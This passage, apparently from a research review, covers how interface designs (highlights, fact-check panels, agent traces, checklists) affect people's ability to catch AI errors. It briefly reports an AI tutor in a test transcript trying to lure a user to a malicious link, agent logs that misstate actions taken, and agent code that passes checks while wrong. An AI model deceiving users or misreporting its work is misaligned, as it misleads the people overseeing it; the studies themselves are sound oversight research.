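Highlighting helped people decline wrong advice. They also seemed to follow correct advice less often, but that drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of following correct advice to following wrong advice, from 1.17 to 1.62. On the jar estimates, no intervention improved this ratio.

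Compared with the control group, people with highlights also spent longer on the advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

The results may conflict with those of the medical study because Bo and colleagues made people commit to an answer first. A red word might then give them a reason to keep their answer, while the amount of text that isn't red may reassure someone who has no answer of their own. Neither study tested this explanation. More importantly, colouring improbable words did not reliably help people separate good answers from bad in either study.

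The disclaimer's success is only weak evidence for relying on warnings. Each person saw it just four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that users may learn to ignore it. In Skitka's flight simulator, printing "Verify" beside every instruction had no effect on errors.

### Highlights that link an answer to its facts

Highlights that link to supporting facts do not depend on probability, so they do not flag harmless words just for being improbable. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to mark the key facts in a question and then mark the same facts wherever they appeared in the reasoning. The screen showed each matching pair in colour, and the researchers called the result a highlighted chain of thought.

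Sixty-three students each judged whether ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions were right. Some saw the highlights and others saw the same kind of answers without them. They had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.48% | 78.82% |
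| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.83% | 72.21% |

Highlights saved about 15 seconds per answer but lowered the catch rate by 17 points. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which counted running out of time as a judgement of "incorrect". Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. That would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones.

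One of the errors that students accepted shows how a link can mislead. The question was how many field goals a kicker scored in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The model highlighted two in the passage and answered "two". The students could confirm that both were real, but the model had left out a third, which ended the game and was described in the same passage. In another case, the model highlighted all the right numbers but multiplied 17 by 241 to get 4,100 instead of 4,097.

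Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve reviewers' overall accuracy on most real datasets, because models are usually right. The arithmetic is sound, but reviewers would also accept more wrong answers. Of 100 answers with 10 wrong, a reviewer with these rates would judge about 82 correctly with highlights and 78 without, but highlights would raise the number of wrong answers accepted from 2.8 to 4.5. A tutor checking practice problems might accept that increase to save time, but a person checking drug doses should not accept it.

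Highlights that mark missing support have produced a better result. For *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) planted false or unsupported claims in answers about fictional company documents. Twelve people used the answers to complete a quiz and could open the documents at any time. Without highlights, they got 78.1% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 84.4% when suspect sentences were highlighted in one colour and to 87.5% when separate colours marked contradictions and unsupported claims. Adding written reasons did not measurably improve accuracy (86.9%), though people tended to rank that version as the most useful.

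The quality of the marks probably explains much of this success. The detector, GPT-5, flagged all 104 planted sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, so readers could trust unmarked text. Accuracy was lower in an exploratory follow-up with deliberately wrong labels. The test measured how well people extracted facts, not how often they rejected a bad answer, and they could open the document that settled each question with one click. Teams may not see the same benefit if their detector misses errors or their reviewers have no source to open.

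### The error without a mark

A property manager asks a model to summarise a lease. The interface highlights words with an uncertainty above 0.3, shown here in bold:

> The lease runs for five years from 1 March. The landlord reviews the rent **annually**, and the tenant can leave after **three** years with six months' notice. The landlord pays for repairs to the roof.

The manager looks up the rent review and the break clause, finds that the summary has both right, and approves it. But the summary says the landlord pays for the roof, and under this lease the tenant does. The model was trained on many leases in which the landlord pays, so it wrote "landlord" with an uncertainty of only 0.04. Its uncertainty was higher for "annually", partly because "every year" would have done as well. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would highlight more correct words but still not "landlord".

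Scoring whole claims removes much of the noise from wording. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) scores spans, phrases that each carry one checkable piece of information. In its example, a model writes that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. A good span display would mark only "1901", since the prize came in 1903. Word-level scores might also mark "physicist", which is correct but less predictable, and a single score for the whole sentence would not show where the error is.

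Zhang and colleagues had a model answer each question 20 more times, then scored each claim in the original answer by how often the new answers contradicted it. They trained a small network to estimate these reference scores from the model's internal activity, without the extra answers. Five independent annotators also checked 2,000 spans against outside sources, which makes it possible to calculate how many errors a display based on the reference scores would leave unmarked.

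| Mark spans scoring at least | Marked spans | Marked spans that were wrong | Errors left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 291 | 78% | about 147 of 373 (39%) |
| 0.2 | 438 | 64% | about 91 of 373 (24%) |

A lower threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms, and a quarter of the errors still go unmarked. Many of these are claims that the model gets wrong in the same way every time, so its repeated answers don't differ. The trained network might detect some errors that the reference scores miss, but it learned from those scores and may miss the same errors.

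Readers have understandable reasons to treat unmarked text as checked. They have learned from spell-checkers that a word without a red line is fine, and several programmers interviewed by Vasconcelos and colleagues read unhighlighted code the same way. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." Looking up the marked words also feels like a complete check, particularly when they turn out to be right. And readers would lose most of the time that highlights save if they checked the unmarked text just as carefully.

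The result is an omission error, as in the flight simulator. Missing material makes the problem worse because an interface cannot highlight it. The base 7 program, for instance, also lacked a step for one special case. Of the nine programmers who saw its likely edits highlighted, three fixed the stray "0" but submitted the program without that step. Programmers in the other groups made the same mistake about as often, so the highlights may not have caused it, but they did not make it less common either.

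### When to use highlights and how to label them

Highlights are worth using when they match real errors in the kind of text reviewers will see, the detector misses few errors, and reviewers have a source or test that can settle each doubt. Checking a summary against a short set of documents can meet all three conditions. Raw token probabilities usually fail the first, so they are a poor default for a review screen even though they take almost no computation. If one missed error could do serious harm, reviewers still need to check the unmarked text and can at most use highlights to decide where to begin.

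The label should describe how the software chose the marks, because readers who see "uncertain" may assume that everything unmarked is certain. None of these studies compared labels, so the following wording is only a starting point.

| What the highlight shows | Label for the highlight | Note on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Low token probability | "Other wording was likely here" | "Unmarked statements may be false" |
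| Likely edit | "People often change code like this" | "Unmarked code may be wrong or incomplete" |
| Link to a source | "Based on this passage" | "The answer may omit other passages" |
| No support found | "Not found in these documents" | "Automated check only; it can miss errors" |

If the team has measured how many errors its detector misses, the note should give the number. A general warning is easier to mistake for reassurance than a specific one, such as "In our tests, 4 in 10 errors had no highlight." Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting a mark in the margin where code is likely to be missing.

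Labels may not change how people read, so the team should also insert known errors into both marked and unmarked text, then compare the catch rates of reviewers who see the highlights and reviewers who don't. If reviewers with highlights catch more of the marked errors but fewer of the unmarked ones, the display is drawing their attention away from the errors the detector misses.

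## Explanations, confidence scores and evidence shown beside an answer

A designer can put a panel beside an answer instead of colouring the answer itself. Suppose a reviewer has to judge a chatbot's statement that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae, and a second AI model has already checked it. The panel could show that model's verdict ("accurate"), its reasons, its confidence ("65%") or only the web pages and quotations it found. The verdict, reasons and confidence score all convey the model's conclusion, but a reviewer who sees only the pages and quotations has to reach their own.

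### Ten versions of one fact-checking screen

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared these options at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from real answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, and had trained fact-checkers establish whether each was accurate. They also built an AI checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran the checker 50 times on every sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

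The main results cover the 280 sentences on which that confidence was 62% or lower. The checker judged 60.5% of them correctly. Ten separate groups of about 72 online workers judged the sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the checker's output. The table lists the main versions, with significant differences from "nothing" in bold.

| Shown to the rater | Accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
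|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | **73.3%** | **79.3%** | 64.0% |
| Reasons without a verdict | No significant change | **Higher** | Lower, not significantly |
| Verdict alone | No significant change | **Higher** | Lower, not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | No significant change | **Higher** | **Lower** |
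| Quotations, reasons and verdict | 69.8% | **86%** | **About 45%** |
| All of these and confidence | No significant change | **84%** | **Lower** |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

(The 45% is not in the paper but follows from the other figures in its row and the checker's accuracy. One caption puts unassisted accuracy at 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the two columns on the right.)

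When the AI checker was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and reasons judged about 45% of sentences correctly, whereas they would have judged 61.5% correctly without any AI. The screen displayed warnings in several places that its contents could be misleading. The problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy because the raters' gains when the checker was right offset their losses when it was wrong.

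A verdict alone did not cause significant overreliance, but a verdict with either reasons or a confidence score did. Perhaps people find a verdict easier to set aside when nothing supports it. But the groups were small enough that a modest effect could have gone undetected, so the result is weak grounds for showing verdicts alone.

Quotations with search results were the only help that raised overall accuracy. Raters who saw the checker's reasons without its verdict did not improve significantly. Bo and colleagues found a similar result on logic questions when they hid GPT-4o's answer but showed its reasoning. Raw search results did not help either, and raters spent longest on them, so the checker seems to have helped by selecting the quotations. Raters took longer with every kind of help than when working alone.

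### Letting confidence decide who judges

Confidence scores can also be useful without being displayed, for deciding which cases a person sees. In routing, the software accepts an answer when the AI's confidence is above a threshold and sends the other cases to people.

Over all 1,918 sentences, the checker was 87.7% accurate and a majority vote of unassisted raters was 80.6% accurate. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences, the vote was right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Sending those sentences, 14.6% of the total, to people therefore raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably overstates it slightly.

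When raters also had quotations, routing reached 91.3%. But many of them had taken part in earlier rounds, and practice affected the results. In a later round, unassisted individuals had improved to 74.1% on the hard sentences. Quotations no longer helped them significantly, and the full panel with confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Routing then reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, so practice may explain much of the earlier two-point gain. A team that adopts such a panel should measure its effect again after reviewers have used it for a few months.

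The checker's reliability also affects which panel looks best. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, showing quotations, reasons and a verdict would give higher accuracy than quotations alone once the checker was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, accepting the checker's verdicts without a human would be more accurate still. A company might keep a person anyway to catch the remaining errors, but that person would be using the panel that makes errors hardest to catch. The exact percentages mean little because the rates would surely differ on easier sentences. Still, Jain and colleagues gained nothing by matching panels to the checker's confidence, probably because the checker alone did better wherever it was confident.

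### Smaller gains on a wider range of tasks

Fact-checking suits this approach because people can often settle a question by checking a web page. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) reports a test of the approach on 1,886 questions. Besides fact-checking, the questions covered long reading passages, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 420 people answered without help from the study's tools.

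GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of people. The best routing method reached 69.3%, but its gain of 0.4 points over the model alone is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was of little use in identifying them.

On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this. A model that judges 77% of transcripts correctly and reports 77% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy on average, but a reviewer cannot use that score to choose which transcripts to read.

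Reviewers might instead learn from experience when to be wary. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found that 577 people offered less money to use a diagram-drawing tool after watching it make more mistakes. Mistakes on easy diagrams did not put them off significantly more than mistakes on hard ones. A reviewer cannot use such general caution to tell which answer to doubt.

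Xu and colleagues also showed 46 people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The results below cover 122 questions on which the model had low confidence.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who adopted its suggestion | 77% | 61% |
| Accuracy with the two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Accuracy without assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% |

People could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones, with a d′ of about 0.5 if declining a suggestion counts as a rejection. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when it was correct.

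Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but the bottom row shows that on questions the model got wrong, people who saw its answers did no worse than people who did not. The questions were so hard that most people would have been wrong anyway. By the standard Jain and colleagues used, overreliance means doing worse than without help, so the two answers caused none. An adoption rate of 61% is worrying, but measuring the harm it does requires comparison with an unassisted group.

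In another method, GPT-5-mini divided each question into smaller ones, and people answered those where its confidence was low. This method gave the wrong final answer for every deception transcript in the test. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the case into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

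### Assistance on AI safety tasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) studied tasks closer to the work of an AI overseer. In it, 416 people rated 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by agents, lies by language models and biased answers. Unassisted panels of three were right 62.5% of the time, against 65.3% for Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The panels were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%.

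The researchers tried to prevent overreliance. Their first form of help showed three candidate answers in random order, with reasons but no confidence scores. In the second, Gemini broke the task into parts, this time explaining how each part related to the original question.

| | No assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| **Three candidate answers from Sonnet** | | |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
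| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| **Task divided by Gemini** | | |
| All items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. With Sonnet's candidates, always choosing the correct answer when either the person or the model had it would have scored only about 72%, down from 78%. On detailed unsafe plans by agents, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with divided tasks. Offering alternatives did not protect people much from a wrong top candidate. On the items about lying, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the responses that picked a candidate picked the right one.

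Shi and colleagues say these comparisons are observational and do not establish that the assistance caused the drop. On two of the eight datasets, the assistants also lacked web search, while the comparison models had it. That could explain some of the lost accuracy, particularly on factual questions, but search played no part in judging the agents' plans.

Routing did not make up for the harm done by the assistance. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of assistance, even the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the human or the model did better alone. One reason is that routing sent 60–70% of items to the model, including most of those where the assistance had been useful. Some of the harm also remained on items the model got wrong.

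The same data give a good reason to keep people involved. Human errors correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other (0.60). A person therefore adds more to a model's judgement than a second model does, but much of that advantage is lost if the panel leads the person to repeat the model's mistakes.

### When checking costs less than doing

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, which may explain why quotations help where reasons do not. In the paper's main example, an AI reports that a maze has a route to the exit. A person who doubts this has to search the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

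They compare the drawn route to a certificate in computer science, which is information that makes a solution quick to check even if it was slow to find. For example, it may take a very long search to settle whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match, but anyone can check a finished colouring border by border.

On this account, an explanation does not have to describe how the AI reached its answer. A route drawn through a maze would be just as useful if the AI had guessed it. A list of the factors behind a prediction that someone will reoffend may describe the model faithfully, but it gives a judge no way to check the prediction. An explanation may also be able to prove a claim but not disprove it. A valid route proves that the maze has an exit, but a route that runs into a wall does not prove that there is none. Similarly, a good quotation can confirm a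 claim, but failing to find one does not refute it.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier studies to see where people working with AI explanations beat both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer. It did not happen in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, people working with the AI beat both, but they also did so without explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, and explanations vary in how much checking they allow.

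Experiments give the idea firmer support. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, a separate study from the one on highlighted code, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. For example, if an AI were wrong 10% of the time and each missed error took the reviewer 30 minutes to repair, accepting answers unread would lead to an average of 3 minutes of repair per answer.

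| Way of checking | Minutes | Worth the reviewer's time? |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the task | 10 | No |
| Work through a long explanation | 8 | No |
| Compare the answer with a quotation | 1 | Yes |

The long explanation makes checking easier, but not enough to change what the reviewer does. If redoing the task took only two minutes, the reviewer would check with or without a quotation. Explanations should therefore matter most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

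In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, explanations reduced this overreliance, and they reduced it more when they were easier to follow. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced it. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were simple or that came with a hard maze.

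A maze solution is unusually easy to check, since anyone can see a line cross a wall. But the same reasoning helps explain a puzzling DeepMind result. The panel with quotations, reasons and a verdict contained all the material that made quotations useful on their own, yet people who saw it did much worse when the checker was wrong. This suggests that ease of checking isn't all that matters. The verdict and reasons may have given raters a persuasive answer to accept, which takes less effort than reading the quotations.

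The example also shows how reviewers can have less reason to check answers as an AI improves. If the error rate falls to 1%, a reviewer who accepts an answer unread loses 18 seconds on average, so even the one-minute check takes more time than it saves. However, the reviewer's lost time may be a poor measure of what is at stake, since harm to a patient is far more serious than the reviewer losing 30 minutes.

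### A score for explanations

A designer who accepts this account needs a way to tell whether an explanation exposes errors. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) call this quality error verifiability and propose a score for it. Readers judge an answer first without an explanation and then with one. The score records how often the second judgement is correct in each of four groups. The figures here are invented.

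| | Misjudged without the explanation | Judged correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Right answers | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The score is the plain average of the four cells:

v = ¼ (0.30 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.95) = 0.69

Each cell counts equally, however many answers it holds, so a reader who accepts every answer scores only 0.5. Separating easy-to-judge answers from hard ones shows whether the explanation corrects bad judgements or worsens good ones.

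Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The rest of the study used language models as readers. Their judgements agreed only moderately with the students' (a kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the results below are only suggestive for human reviewers.

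More capable models did not write explanations that were easier to check. Training raised accuracy on school arithmetic by as much as 56 points but left verifiability roughly unchanged, and across seven models the most accurate tended to have among the lowest verifiability scores. After one model went through the training stage that rewards answers people prefer, readers' accuracy on arithmetic errors that had already fooled them fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues suspect that fluent writing hides the clues to errors. Stronger models also make their mistakes on harder questions, which may account for part of the difference between models.

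Adding new information helped. For mathematics, a model compared the working with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out disagreements, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. Rewriting explanations in a clearer style did not reliably help. Hedging the answers that the answering model was least sure of usually raised scores by less than 0.02, and worked no better than hedging every answer. A team with a limited budget would therefore do better to spend it on an independent check than on better-written explanations.

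### Crowd workers and experts

Most of this evidence comes from people paid by the hour or the task to judge things they have no stake in. They may accept wrong answers because they want to finish. If so, the results would be weak evidence of how a radiologist or a security analyst would respond to the same displays.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found some support for this objection. They list nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those that found it used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Two used people with relevant training on work unlike their own. Three tested experts on their own kind of task and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on their own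 kind of task. (Five, two and three make ten, not nine, so at least one of the survey's counts is off.)

Paying people for accuracy helped in the maze experiments but not at DeepMind, which suggests that lack of motivation was not the main cause of the problem there. Jain and colleagues offered some DeepMind raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus seems to have made them try harder, since unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences that the checker got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the verdict and reasons still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus. Practice did not prevent the problem either, since the full panel made raters do worse even in the later round, when they were more skilled.

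Studies of experts also count against the strong form of the objection. A biased model misled hospital clinicians who were diagnosing conditions they treat, and professional pilots shut down the wrong engine in a simulator. A weaker form of the objection remains, because neither group had a real patient or aircraft at risk and they might have been more careful at work.

Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the difference mostly to incentives, but their survey cannot separate incentives from ease of checking. Experts have more at stake in their own field, and they can also spot a wrong answer faster. Crowd workers in these studies often had to predict an event that nobody could check at the time. If ease of checking were the cause, we would expect the same division between studies even if everyone tried equally hard. It would also explain why clinicians went wrong, since a chest X-ray often does not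 settle a diagnosis.

Crowd studies therefore probably exaggerate how often experts will accept errors in work they can easily check. They are a better guide to how experts judge answers at the edge of their knowledge, which people who oversee strong AI models often have to do. Quotations and test results are the safer default for both groups. If reviewers also need the verdict, the interface can show it only after they have recorded their own (a form of cognitive forcing).

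A team can test a panel the same way as highlights, by giving reviewers answers that contain known errors. If reviewers accept more of the errors with the panel than without it, the team should remove the verdict and reasons first and keep the quotations.

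## Traces of what an agent did

A reviewer can check a single statement against a quotation, but an agent may visit dozens of web pages or edit many files before it reports a result, and an error at any step can make that result wrong. The trace records these steps for the reviewer. Reading a full trace can take longer than doing the task by hand, but a short summary can leave out the step that failed.

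### What the reviewer sees

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser, runs code and handles files, has most of the usual parts of a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes its display, which has a plan, a text entry for each action, summaries of groups of actions, regular screenshots and a final answer. Coding agents usually add test results, but none of these parts is a complete record of what an agent did.

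| Part of the trace | What it shows | What a reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Steps the agent intended to take | Steps it skipped or did differently |
| Action list | Each click, search or command | One wrong action among many |
| Summary | What a group of actions achieved, in the agent's words | Faults in carrying out those actions |
| Screenshots | The page at certain moments | Anything further down the page |
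| Test results | Whether the code passed | Requirements that no test covers |
| Final answer | The result | Assumptions behind it |

Even experienced developers take shortcuts when reviewing this material. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result afterwards. They found agent-written code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes another shortcut, treating the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Interviews can reveal such habits, but measuring how many errors they let through requires an experiment.

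### Faults that people missed in the full trace

In the first of three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to run three Magentic-UI tasks at the same time. All of them knew how agents work, but none had used this system. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together produced wrong results for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve price comparisons.

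The faults were small. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two. The participant read the log and believed it. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the section with the recipes, although the section's heading was visible.

The price comparison task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

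Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong, so they could miss an estimated price that looked plausible. Others saw a problem and did nothing about it. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website, then said, "I'm just gonna trust it." A shorter trace might help people who rely on the final answer, but those who ignored a problem had already seen the evidence.

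### A flowchart, citations or a specification

The second study compared three shorter displays, with the full trace still available beside them. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The citation design gave a written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and ticked off each requirement the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example, that the buyer of a museum membership did not want to bring guests.

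Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished tasks with each design. Two of the three answers were wrong.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is only suggestive, because each design was tested on different tasks and the specification may have had the easier ones. The participants' written explanations are more useful. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, as in "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart encourages this judgement because it can show that the agent opened the right website and then the right directory, but not that it misread an entry there. Participants approve of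 the method and assume the agent carried it out correctly.

With the specification, by contrast, some participants could not tell how the separate items fitted together, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other designs. But they liked seeing the assumptions, and one ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. On average, participants liked the full trace least, though those who also ranked the displays by usefulness for checking put it first.

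### A checklist linked to the trace

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshots.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use a web browser freely and had about five minutes per answer.

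| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare effects measured in different units:

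g = J × (new average − old average) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much results vary within each group. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the effect. For the time to reject a wrong answer, the difference is 229.6 − 270.8, or −41.2 seconds, and s is about 61.7 seconds. Dividing gives −0.67, and multiplying by a J of 0.97 gives −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

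A large g can still be unreliable. The interval for time includes zero, so the study does not establish that the new interface was faster. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and the researchers compared several subsets of answers, which makes it more likely that one would stand out by chance. The calculation for these two rows treats every answer as independent, although the same person could give more than one, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

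The small rise in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers. The published averages imply that they rejected two right answers with the standard trace and none with the new interface, and that they rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each.

The interface may still affect the catch rate. With 24 wrong answers per interface, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 28 percentage points in either direction. A team would need almost 400 wrong answers per interface to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 64%. A study of 12 people is well suited to finding out what kinds of fault reviewers overlook and why. It may also detect a very large effect, but it cannot rank two reasonable designs.

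The increase in misplaced confidence is still worth taking seriously because it has a plausible cause. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly listed as met got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks made people more confident. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss an error elsewhere.

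### Code that passes its checks

A passing test, like a green tick, can reassure a reviewer. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this reassurance lets a fault through. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks participants had to run before submitting it. In the remaining two it failed those checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

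The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, behavioural oversight is what they were observed doing to check, and effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

| Kind of oversight | Result on tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Perceived | Confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 failures (79%) |
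| Behavioural | At least one check beyond the required one in 65 of 71 tasks (92%) |
| Effective | Defect fixed in 28 of 71 tasks (39%) |

These participants' confidence and the number who had run extra checks gave little indication that most of the defects were still there. Average confidence was almost as high after a failure (4.12 in the first round of tasks) as after a success (4.30).

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings after the task, and finding a defect may make people feel thorough. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they dealt with the defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they did not (5.8 minutes), but the longer time includes the work of fixing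 it. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate successes from failures.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

### How a missing refund gets through

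One task was to calculate what each member owed. Approved charges counted towards the total, refunds reduced it and cancelled charges had no effect. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them. If a member paid 50 dollars and got 50 back, the total should have been zero, but the code returned 50.

A reviewer runs the required checks, and the code passes. The reviewer then reruns the example from the task description and gets the right result. Next, the reviewer asks the agent to check its work without naming anything to look for, so the agent may not bring up refunds. The reviewer then tries a more thoughtful test with a cancelled charge, and the code passes because it handles cancellations correctly. After these three extra checks, the reviewer still has no evidence about refunds.

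Testing a charge with an equal refund, or reading the code carefully, would expose the fault. Even then, the reviewer has to realise that 50 is the wrong total, correct the code and test it again. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in all 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| Where the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
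| Tested a specific risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the reviewer left a specific requirement untested. An interface that prompts people to "check carefully" would probably not help these reviewers much, since most already believed they had. They needed to know which requirements were still unchecked.

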